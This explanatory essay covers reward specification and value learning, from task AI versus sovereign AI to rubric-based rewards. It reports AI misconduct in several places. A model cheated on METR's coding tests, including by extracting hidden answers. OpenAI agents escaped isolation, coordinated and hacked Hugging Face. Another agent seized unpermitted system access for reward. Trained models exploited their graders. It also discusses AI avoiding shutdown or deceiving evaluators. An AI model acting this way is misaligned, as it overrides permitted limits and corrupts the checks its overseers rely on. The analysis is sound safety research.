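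They tested this in simulations of pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment and motorway traffic. For each simulation, they took two reference rewards from earlier research and measured how closely a new reward's ranking of 500 recorded episodes matched theirs. A score of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated ones and −1 means opposite ones. The main comparison was with a reward written entirely by a language model.

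For an insulin reward that prioritized reducing health risks, the language model scored 0.27 when it wrote the reward directly from a realistic description of the goal, while the new method scored 0.85 with the same description. A more detailed description, written by a language model that had seen the reference reward's code, didn't help the direct approach, which scored 0.21. But for one of the traffic rewards, the direct approach scored 0.27 with the realistic description and the new method scored about zero.

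Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used no human judges. The preferences came from the reference rewards or from a language model that had read the description, so the experiments don't show whether people could choose sensibly between invented outcomes, some of them physically impossible. The researchers also didn't train any system on the new rewards, because that would have taken too much computation, so the results don't show whether a reward that ranks 500 recorded episodes well would still work well when a system is trained to maximise it.

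## How much easier the bounded task is

The fifth premise compares an order like the one for a strawberry with a reward for all human values, so it can be true even if both are hard to specify. The table compares the two, assuming the same very capable machine receives both.

| | "Put a strawberry on this plate" | "Do what is best by humanity's values" |
|---|---|---|
| What somebody must describe | An edible strawberry, the plate, and the unacceptable ways of getting one there | Everything worth having, and how much of one thing to give up for another |
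| Whose values matter | Those of the person giving the order and anyone the errand affects | Everyone's, combined into one ranking |
| How far the effects should reach | A shop and a kitchen, for about an hour | Everything the machine can affect, for as long as it can |
| Whether people can answer questions midway | Yes, and they usually know the answer | Yes, but many questions concern futures nobody has considered |
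| How much power the work takes | Very little | As much as the machine can get |
| When the work ends | When the strawberry is on the plate | Never |

For the errand, designers can largely avoid the problem of combining people's values. Ana, Ben and Chloe disagree about what to put on an island, but all three would object to a machine that robbed a shopper to get a strawberry. The machine's designers therefore don't have to decide how much weight to give each person's values.

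The limits on reach and power are less secure. A bounded task leaves the designers with fewer questions to answer, but it doesn't make the machine less capable, so they also need something like an impact penalty to restrain it.

### From "impossibly" to "insanely" difficult

Yudkowsky's case for building a task AI first starts from how it differs from a sovereign. According to Arbital, a task AI can ask its user about anything unclear before and during the job, provided it notices the ambiguity. It needs only enough power to carry out its orders, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Designers might forbid a task AI to model human minds in detail, which would make it harder for it to manipulate anyone. Describing "cure cancer" in a way that rules out killing the patients is hard, but it might still be simpler than describing everything that matters.

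Arbital's estimate that a task AI might lower the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult" rests on these advantages. The estimate is a judgement, not a measurement, and Yudkowsky is less certain than the phrase suggests. In comments on the page, he gives a probability of more than 50 per cent that a sovereign is much harder to build than a cautious task AI. But he also allows that almost all of the difficulty may lie in getting an AI to do anything its designers specify and in keeping its goals stable as it changes itself, in which case a sovereign would be only about 1 per cent harder.

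A passage in *AGI Ruin* fits this second possibility. Yudkowsky writes that practically all of the difficulty lies in building a usefully powerful AI that isn't certain to kill everyone. Getting the chance below 5 per cent would then take only slightly more effort, and he considers trolley problems irrelevant. If he is right, disagreements about what people value add little to the difficulty of building a first safe AI, whatever task it is given.

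Listing the sovereign's problems first, as he advises, helps researchers find the problems that both assignments share. A researcher might list four of the sovereign's problems: who counts as a person, how to combine people's wishes, what happens to the goal when the machine adopts a new theory of physics, and why the machine would let people switch it off. The strawberry errand makes the first two much easier, but the other two remain. Someone who began with the errand might picture a kitchen robot, which wouldn't discover new physics, and never think of the third problem.

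Some researchers suspect that the small task is harder to define than all human values. A mathematician might find a short definition of "what this agent wants" that applies to any agent, including a human. But the meaning of "without undesirable side effects" depends on much of what people care about, so a strawberry order that includes this phrase may be harder to define than it looks. Yudkowsky replied that designers would have to learn people's preferences about unfamiliar outcomes from data collected while the AI was still weak. By the time those preferences mattered, the AI could deceive the people judging it.

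Defenders of task AI also argue that time will be limited. Once one group can build very capable AI, others may follow within months or a few years, and nobody expects to have coherent extrapolated volition working by then. This makes a task AI the better choice, even if a definition of human wishes would turn out to be shorter.

### Copying a strawberry cell for cell

Putting a strawberry on a plate doesn't require superintelligence, so Yudkowsky also uses a much harder example. An AI must put two strawberries on a plate and then do nothing else. The strawberries must be identical at the cellular level, but not necessarily at the molecular level.

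Each part of the challenge tests something different. Copying the cells requires technology that doesn't exist, so the AI has to be very capable. If it copies a strawberry when it could have done something else, its designers have managed to direct it. If it then stops, it is probably corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down. The challenge stands in for what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a task large enough to change humanity's long-term prospects, such as preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI.

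The copying task has only some of the advantages in the table. It involves one kind of object and has an end, but it requires enormous power. A user can tell whether a shopping plan is acceptable, but hardly anyone could look at the design of a machine that assembles living cells and see what else it might do. The bounded tasks that would matter most for humanity's safety are likely to be like this, so the ease of buying a strawberry is weak evidence that they would be easy too.

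Critics find the strawberry-copying challenge unnatural. Human upbringing has produced many people who care about dogs, but nobody who cares only about copying a strawberry. One critic thinks it would be far easier to build an AI that fills the future with dogs than one that copies a single strawberry. He also doubts that a trained mind would stop after one success. A habit of thought that led an AI to breed one puppy would probably lead it to breed another, and to protect itself so that it could.

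He adds that an AI with good values might fail the test. About 1.8 people die every second, and an AI that cared about them would want to help them once the strawberries were on the plate. Passing therefore isn't necessary for a good outcome, and it might be harder than the kind of alignment people need. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because an AI that went on to treat malaria would fail, as would one that went on to cover the countryside with strawberries.

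Another objection is that "nothing else" has no clear boundary, since the atoms have to come from somewhere and the computers use energy. A defender replied that people could put the materials in a room, or in a football stadium if necessary, and require only that the AI not steer the larger world. The same critic proposed a replacement test in which a robot enters a stranger's home and makes coffee. But a robot could do that with little intelligence while a person watched every step. The coffee test shares the advantages of the simple strawberry errand, so it shows little about how to direct a machine that people can't supervise.

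### Where Yudkowsky and Christiano part

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that a task AI gains much safety from taking its orders directly from people. In an exchange with Yudkowsky on Arbital, he compares a genie with what he calls a pseudo-genie. When the genie would ask a person what to do, the pseudo-genie usually predicts the answer and acts on its prediction, and only occasionally asks.

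Christiano thinks a genie that always asks would soon become impractical. Suppose a decision about a new hospital requires advice from ten AI systems. Each system needs a person to make another decision, which requires advice from ten more systems. After three rounds, there are 1,111 decisions to make, including the original.

Christiano also argues that a genie needs to make predictions about people, because to carry out an order harmlessly it has to know what its user would call harm. He sees little hope of defining harm in any other way. If he is right, the short order to fetch a strawberry depends on much of the knowledge that it is supposed to avoid under the fifth premise.

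Yudkowsky answered with the example of a cautious genie asked to make a burrito. The genie could do this without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI cooking on society. It would try not to affect things needlessly, and would tell its user about any large effects it expected. It might avoid some harmless actions and ask some unnecessary questions, but it wouldn't need a complete understanding of harm. He thinks this kind of caution is plausibly much easier to learn than everything people value, though still not easy.

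Christiano then questioned whether bad predictions would be disastrous. Both men mainly fear a machine that intelligently pursues goals alien to people. A pseudo-genie that is slightly wrong about its user would do things she doesn't quite want for a while, which is regrettable but much like any other factual mistake. A machine doesn't need a subtle grasp of human values to predict that she won't give an order that leads to her own death. A trained model could also flag any order with even a 1 per cent chance that she would strongly object to it. Christiano's one condition is that the machine must not search for plans that get past this check.

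Yudkowsky expects that condition to fail. If any part of the system searches for proposals that people will approve, it may find one that they approve by mistake and that kills them. The machine would have correctly predicted their approval, so better predictions wouldn't help. Yudkowsky told Christiano that a design that never killed anyone except through a factual error would solve the whole problem in principle, and that Christiano hadn't yet presented one.

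Christiano's narrower claim was that if a genie is safe when it asks people, the pseudo-genie based on it can cause a catastrophe only by predicting their answers wrongly. Yudkowsky mostly accepted this, as long as people answered the occasional real question as they would have after hearing all the others. Christiano also made the stronger claim that if the user behaved sensibly, only an obviously and badly wrong prediction could cause a catastrophe. He set aside the possibility that the machine might predict strange answers because it believed it was in a simulation.

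The stronger claim depends on who finds the error obvious. Yudkowsky imagines ten barrels that a person can look into but a machine can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth contains white balls. The machine predicts "red", which is reasonable given the earlier barrels, but the person finds the mistake absurd. The hidden contents stand for parts of people's values that no amount of earlier evidence fully determines.

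A machine that always acts on its best guess of what the user would say can also miss rare warnings. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in each round of orders that she would say something vital, such as that nobody has checked the wiring. The best guess is always that she says nothing, and it is right 99 times in 100. Over 500 rounds, the chance that a real user would speak up at least once is more than 99 per cent, but the machine would never receive the warning. It could avoid this by choosing its predictions at random according to their probabilities, if it had estimated those probabilities well.

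Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how well a task AI would predict people. Yudkowsky thinks that most task AIs worth building wouldn't predict people reliably when a real person's answer matters most. Christiano thinks his argument requires less accuracy than people have when they predict one another. Yudkowsky compared the problem to a space shuttle, which one seal at the wrong temperature can destroy, and suspected that Christiano didn't share his sense that small flaws add up to disaster. Christiano thought their practical disagreements came mostly from different approaches to research.

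### An AI whose goal is to follow instructions

A related proposal applies the idea of limited orders to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* recommends giving such a system the central goal of following its users' instructions. The system would learn what people usually mean by their words, without having to learn what those people want most deeply.

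The essay compares this kind of AI to a good employee. If her boss asks her to increase sales of one product, she doesn't do it by ruining the sales of another. If he says he needs a rest, she doesn't cancel a month of appointments without asking, even if she is sure he would love a holiday. The AI would likewise do what its user meant and check before doing anything with large consequences. Nobody would have to settle ethics before building it, and it would stop when told to.

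The proposal relies on correcting the AI as it develops. Its users would ask it how it interpreted various commands, tell it to be honest about its goals, and retrain it when they disliked the answers. This could work if the AI took months or years to progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and if it already followed instructions fairly well. But a deceptive AI could give reassuring answers. The essay also estimates that language models understand what people mean more than 90 per cent of the time, but offers no evidence. If the true rate were close to 90 per cent, nearly one order in ten would go wrong unless a check caught the mistake.

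Even if the AI's understanding were perfect, its goal would still pose a problem. The AI has to care about future instructions, because otherwise it might prevent its user from changing her mind about the present one. But a machine determined to follow every future instruction has a reason to gather power, in case she asks for something difficult, and to avoid being switched off, since it can't follow orders after that. According to the essay, these problems aren't trivial and might rule out the plan if AI improved very fast. The essay describes a complete pause in development as probably wiser, and instruction-following as a better choice than trying to give the first AGI good values.

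### What users could do with the power

An AI that does what it is told will also follow bad orders. Arbital calls this moral hazard and describes it as worse for a task AI than for a sovereign. Users of a task AI face the temptation to misuse it every time they give an order, while the builders of a sovereign face that temptation mainly during development, before the machine gives them special power over anyone.

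The essay on instruction-following adds that ruthless people seem to reach positions of leadership unusually often, so one of them might control the AI. Rivals would target anyone it obeyed, and countries might use violence or espionage to get control of it. If many groups had such systems, one might start a disaster that the others couldn't stop. The author thinks the most likely outcome is that engineers make AI obedient and society then fails to use it well. He hopes leaders would ask their AI systems how to avoid this, though the same systems could advise them on staying in power.

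Limited orders can also add up to an unlimited one. A user might tell one AI to write a detailed plan for making as much profit as possible, which is a bounded task, and tell another to carry it out. A rule against open-ended goals would have to cover the orders' combined effect. Some critics would like such a rule to apply to users as well as AIs, because they fear a future dominated by any single set of values, including one that the AI's users chose.

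Somebody must still decide what the long-term future is for. Yudkowsky would use a task AI to prevent a catastrophe and then leave people time to think about coherent extrapolated volition. This postpones the questions about population size and digital minds, but users could settle them by accident in the meantime. For example, an order to send a thousand probes to claim distant galaxies is a bounded task, but it might determine who gets those galaxies.

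### Bounded tasks in 2026

Recent AI agents are a partial test of the fifth premise, because people give them many tasks with a definite goal, stated limits and an end. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

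METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. The estimate depended on what counted as completing a task. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task doesn't allow. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

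| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Even the first has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. For specification, the spread of the estimates matters more than their values. An automatic check of a program is a proxy for doing the work, much as the observer's button was a proxy for a strawberry. A capable model found ways to pass the check without doing the work. METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions may help. They can't fully solve the problem, because some of the cheating used methods that the tasks already disallowed.

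In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went much further beyond the limits of a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the company was measuring how well its models could attack software, with many of their usual safeguards off. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a particular program and return a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

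OpenAI asked researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate part of the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the message board. People could have stopped the attack midway, but OpenAI didn't know it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

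Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The order described success but gave the agents no acceptable way to fail. "Put a strawberry on this plate" has the same gap, because it doesn't cover what to do if the shop is shut. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

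Agents also kept going after they had worked out how to produce the required data, because they believed the automatic scorer would check whether they had got it in the intended way. Many attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the extra effort couldn't have improved their scores. The enchanted broom had a similar reason to keep pouring, since the cauldron might not be quite full.

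Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that the models often thought of their work as cheating, whereas Fortune (2026) suggested in late July that they may not have. Agents wrote in their reasoning that they had permission to attack only the program in their task, and ethical doubts very rarely changed what they did. The investigators checked this point in only 10 to 30 transcripts and left much of the reading to AI systems they describe as often unreliable. Their evidence shows that some agents understood the limits, but only roughly how many.

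Christiano was right that people's objections would be easy to predict in a case like this, and some agents did predict them. But he was describing a machine that acts on its predictions of what people would say. These agents could predict the objections and attack anyway, so a fuller description of the limits wouldn't necessarily have stopped them.

Training may have taught them to behave this way. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that had to publish a post showing a particular time, on a website that offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of parts of the system it had no permission to use, changed the time and earned its reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model in the attack. OpenAI says it is hard to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable methods in training,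 because people often want an agent to find shortcuts. A reward that penalised every unexpected method would also penalise useful ones.

Instructions had some effect. In a later test, OpenAI found that its agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses for customers. Because it changed both together, the result doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven out of 700 agents.

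Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was surprised by how willingly the agents helped each other. She writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that some risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. A commenter on her post suggests more simply that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communication and concealment helped. That explanation fits the agents that were trying to pass better than those that gave up their own chance of passing. Those agents had been given a bounded task but ended up working on a project with no clear end.

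Nobody told these agents to do what is best for humanity, so their behaviour can't show how much harder that order would be. It does support Yudkowsky's suspicion that much of the difficulty is in getting a machine to keep to any order at all. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused such misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned remedies would work. If training taught the agents to treat limits as obstacles, a sovereign trained the same way might do so too, however well its developers had described what people value.

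## Whether learning values from people removes the need to write them down

The difficulties so far arise when somebody has to state an objective. One reply is that a machine could instead learn what people value from what they do, choose and write. Soares, a researcher at MIRI, points out in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, even if the program did not match its designers' intentions. He discusses ways for the machine to learn what to value from labelled examples.

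Learning values from people doesn't reduce the amount of information the machine needs, because the bound on bits described earlier applies to a file of people's choices just as it does to code. But choices are easier to obtain than code, since people make millions of them in ordinary life and nobody has managed to define friendship in code. It is harder to decide what a choice is evidence of.

### Working backwards from behaviour

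Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. If a driver slows down outside schools and speeds up on empty roads, the algorithm might infer that she wants to arrive soon but cares much more about not hitting a child. This assumes that she is driving the way she means to, so her driving is poor evidence of what she wants if she is drunk.

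*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) describes a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns what the person wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together. If Omar drinks tea every morning except after a bad night, when he has coffee, at least four explanations fit his behaviour.

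| What Omar wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea | He picks what he likes best, except when he is tired |
| Coffee | He picks what he likes least, except when he is tired |
| Nothing in particular | He follows a fixed habit |
| Tea when rested, coffee when tired | He always picks what he likes best |

All four predict every cup Omar drinks, but they would lead a helpful machine to do different things. If he wants tea and chooses badly when tired, the machine should bring him tea after a bad night. If he wants coffee and usually picks what he likes least, it should bring him coffee every day.

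Watching Omar for longer wouldn't be enough to identify his values. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, and they show that any reward function is still compatible with that behaviour. This is because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour fits every reward function.

The possible loss is large. Suppose a machine's actions can be worth anything from 0 to 10 to Omar under one reward function, and it chooses actions worth 7, which is 3 short of the best. If his true reward function is the exact opposite, the best possible score is 0 and the machine gets −7, so it falls 7 short. The two shortfalls always add up to 10, so whatever the machine does, one of them is at least 5, half the worst possible loss.

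### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this doesn't work here if simplicity means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation. Their argument has three steps.

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can compute the behaviour by running the planner on the reward. This takes very little extra code, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
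2. Anyone who has the behaviour can turn it into "he follows a fixed habit" or "he always does exactly what he wants" with a few more lines.
3. Those two explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior also can't separate their true wants from the opposite. "Wants tea and picks the best" becomes "wants coffee and picks the worst" with just two minus signs, one in front of the reward and one in front of the planner.

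Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to describe each of Omar's biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The whole result also depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right explanation is the shortest. They argue that such a language wouldn't be reasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

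Inferring people's values from their choices becomes possible once someone adds normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as choosing sensibly. A common one is that people are noisily rational, so the chance that they choose an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If Omar chooses tea over coffee on 19 mornings out of 20, then tea is worth ln 19, or about 2.9, more to him than coffee. The assumption rules out that he prefers coffee, because it implies that people more often choose the options they value more.

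Learning values from behavior also produces mistakes when people repeatedly do things they regret. By the same calculation, a man who means to sleep at eleven but looks at his phone until one on 19 nights out of 20 values the phone 2.9 more than sleep, so a machine that acted on this result would keep him awake. Researchers have modeled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, but each model covers only the biases somebody thought of.

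People often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. A language model could pick up many of these assumptions from novels, letters and advice columns, in which people explain what somebody wanted and why that person failed to get it. The result is therefore less discouraging for a language model than for a machine that only observed behaviour. But whoever trains the model must decide to treat those explanations as correct, and explanations can differ. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

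Another approach, *assistance games*, is associated with Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The machine tries to satisfy human preferences that it doesn't fully know, and its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask questions and accept corrections. MIRI objected that this reason lasts only while the machine expects to learn something. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It might ask people about colours for years without considering that they don't want the paperclips.

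### Mistaking a means for an end

Developers of language models usually ask people to compare two outputs instead of observing their behaviour. The standard method gives each output a score and assumes that a person is more likely to choose the one with the higher score. If the outputs score 5 and 3, the chance that a person chooses the first is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 88 per cent. The learning algorithm adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

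People also choose things as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that treats vegetables as an end in themselves will cook more of them, although Alice would be happier with a healthier ice cream.

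The paper's main example shows how much damage this can do. It has three states, which we can think of as winter, sowing and harvest on a farm. Winter is worth 0 a day, and each day it has a 1 per cent chance of ending if the farmer is ready to move on. A day of sowing follows, worth -1, and then a day of harvest, worth 500, after which winter returns. The farmer could also sow the same field again instead of going on to the harvest. A normal cycle takes 102 days on average and has a total reward of 499, or about 4.9 a day.

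| | True reward | Sowing slightly overrated | Learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sowing | −1 | 25 | 489 |
| Harvest | 500 | 500 | 495 |
| Daily average, normal cycle | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.7 |
| Daily average, sowing forever | −1 | 25 | 489 |

Suppose the reward function is correct except that it gives 25 for sowing, a twentieth of the reward for the harvest. A machine that maximises this reward will sow forever, because it can collect 25 every day but can harvest only once in 102 days. Its average true reward is −1 a day, the lowest possible. Any reward for sowing above about 4.95, less than 1 per cent of the reward for the harvest, has the same effect.

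The last column shows the reward learned from people's comparisons of single steps from the same starting point, such as a day that ends in sowing and one that ends in winter. People consider the reward so far and everything they expect to follow, so they rate sowing almost as highly as the harvest. The learning algorithm assumes that they consider only the reward so far. Marklund and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that, under this assumption, an algorithm with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states learns each state's long-run value, apart from a constant, and treats it as the reward.

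Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example. Let ε be the daily chance that winter ends and *M* the reward for the harvest. A machine that maximises the learned reward gets a true average of −1 for every ε between 0 and 1, provided that

*M* > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²).

When ε is 0.01, *M* only has to be more than about 1.01. Since sowing loses 1, the theorem covers nearly every case in which the harvest makes up for that loss. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the assumption about how people choose, as it was for the man with the phone.

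The farm is vulnerable because the machine can return to sowing without limit but can't return to the harvest often. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for this example, and they acknowledge that their exact definition of confusing the two kinds of goal is probably too strict for real systems. Longer comparisons would also produce a mixture of reward and long-run value. Other researchers found that if the algorithm learns exactly how far each action falls short of the best one available, maximising that measure still leads to the right behaviour. But approximate versions did badly in their experiments.

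A similar failure occurred in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward gave it credit just for being near the key. Popov's robot arm, which held on to its brick forever, had the same problem with a hand-written reward. Learning the reward from people reproduced a mistake that programmers make when they write one.

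Marklund and colleagues imagine a more serious case, an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for gradually longer. A system trained on comparisons of therapy transcripts might learn to value each short success. It could then keep asking the patient to resist for only one minute and never cure them, since a cured patient would stop coming. A company would probably notice and correct this, but the next version could overvalue some other intermediate step.

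### What language models can state

Barnett's argument about GPT-4 concerns a different way of learning values, in which a language model learns from a very large amount of text and people can ask it which outcomes are good. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a system can state what people value, whether its training reward encodes those values, and whether it acts on them when something else would earn more reward.

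*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, by Barnett, distinguishes a model that understands human values from a value function that people can use. A machine might understand human values perfectly but lie about them or refuse to answer, whereas GPT-4 gave its judgements openly. Barnett expected that developers could ask a later model that also handled images whether an outcome was good, and use its answers as an adequate human value function. By "adequate" he meant about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. He thought *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* had set this standard, since that essay discusses the judgements its reader would make.

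Yudkowsky replied that the hard part had always been getting a particular goal into a machine's preferences, not predicting people's judgements. A more complex goal makes this harder because there is more to get in. He compared progress on prediction to fitting smoother ball bearings to a perpetual motion machine, since the bearings might be part of a working machine but don't fix the reason this one fails.

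Barnett answered that he hadn't disputed this. He argued that if a usable function exists, the machine only has to be given that function as its goal, and a short instruction can refer to it. The code would in effect be "call the model and ask it what's good". One critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone knows nothing about the decision and can't keep up with a fast machine, while a language model could be part of the system and have access to all the system's information.

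As a model learns more about the world, a short instruction can more easily refer to human values, but also to what people will approve of or whatever raises the score. One commenter argued that training tends to select whichever goal is simplest for the model among those that fit, so the result depends on how simple the intended goal is compared with the others. Better knowledge wouldn't necessarily change that comparison, as with the machine that learned about the strawberry observer's button.

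Bensinger, a MIRI colleague of Yudkowsky's, conceded that neither of them had predicted AI would handle language so well before it matched humans in general scientific ability. That supports Barnett's account of why MIRI expected a usable statement of values to be hard to get. If machines had learned to understand English only shortly before becoming superintelligent, people would have had no time to use that understanding. A later reviewer of the post similarly said that in about 2007, people in this debate thought it impossible to get approximate human values into a convenient form without first building something dangerous, and that by 2023 they could see a language model had done it.

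A year later, Barnett restated his point without the history, arguing that people had worried about AI systems that follow a flawed goal to its logical extreme, but language models usually carry out instructions as their users mean them. This described the chatbots of 2024 reasonably well, but it fits the agents of 2026 less well, since some of them have passed automatic tests without doing the work.

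The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised a more specific doubt. Developers had trained GPT-4 on people's ratings, so it gave answers that would look sensible to the raters. He thought this was nearly the same as being sensible, as long as nobody optimised very hard. Developers have since tested this, because they now produce many training rewards by doing something close to asking a language model what's good.

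### Principles and rubrics in ordinary English

Some developers start with written principles. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, for example, describes in ordinary English how the company wants them to behave. In a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model uses such principles to compare pairs of answers, and a reward model is trained on its choices. Another method, QA-LIGN, breaks a constitution into separate questions and grades each answer by them, according to *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

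A rubric lists what a good answer to one question should contain, with a weight for each item. A second language model marks each item as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of items met. Suppose a question about a child's fever has three items: "says when to see a doctor" (weight 5), "gives a safe dose" (weight 3) and "uses clear language" (weight 2). An answer that meets the first and last gets a reward of (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Yang and colleagues describe this as a standard way to train models on tasks with no single correct answer.

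These rewards are written down, in that each item is a sentence with a numerical weight, but nobody has defined "clear language" in code. The grading model learned what the phrase means from text. This makes the designer's job much easier than that of Bostrom's programmer, who had to reduce happiness to memory registers. She still has to choose the items and their weights, which includes deciding how much clarity to give up for safety. Often she leaves this to another language model, which can write thousands of rubrics.

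Principles and rubrics therefore combine writing and learning. The designer can leave something out, as with any hand-written reward, and the grader can misjudge whether an answer meets an item, as with any learned reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error.

### How models exploit their graders

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, on about 12,500 medical questions and 19,800 science questions. In some runs the grader was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and made many mistakes. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on about 92 per cent of rubric items with a panel of three stronger models that were not used in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

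Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the items for which the model had just begun to get credit and calculated the weighted share of them that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

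By the end of the medical run with the weaker grader, about two-thirds of the new credit was for things the model hadn't done. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, that model improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. The model trained with the better grader kept improving. Larger trained models showed the same rise in wrongly credited items, so the problem wasn't limited to a small model.

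The graders made ordinary mistakes. Some gave credit for two things when the answer contained only one, and others accepted a related idea instead of the one the item required. The better grader made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions. The panel isn't a perfect standard either, although its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

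A better grader didn't make up for what the rubrics omitted. Strong judges preferred the model trained with the better grader to the original model when they used the rubric, but they preferred the original when they compared the answers without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so the model learned to include more. The same pattern appeared with pleasantness and variety, but here the omission was in thousands of English checklists.

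Yang and colleagues found a similar divergence with newer models. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and tested it every 20 steps on unfamiliar questions, scored by both that grader and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72 per cent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Constant strictness by the stronger judge would explain lower scores throughout, but not a decline as training continued.

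Rubrics with general items may be especially easy to exploit. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy "well organised" thousands of times without improving the content. Yang and colleagues removed a random part of each rubric at every training step so that no single trick earned a reward every time. With about half the items removed, the average score given by the stronger judge late in training rose from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine. The science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak. Because methods like theirs leave a rubric's defects in place, *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubrics before training instead.

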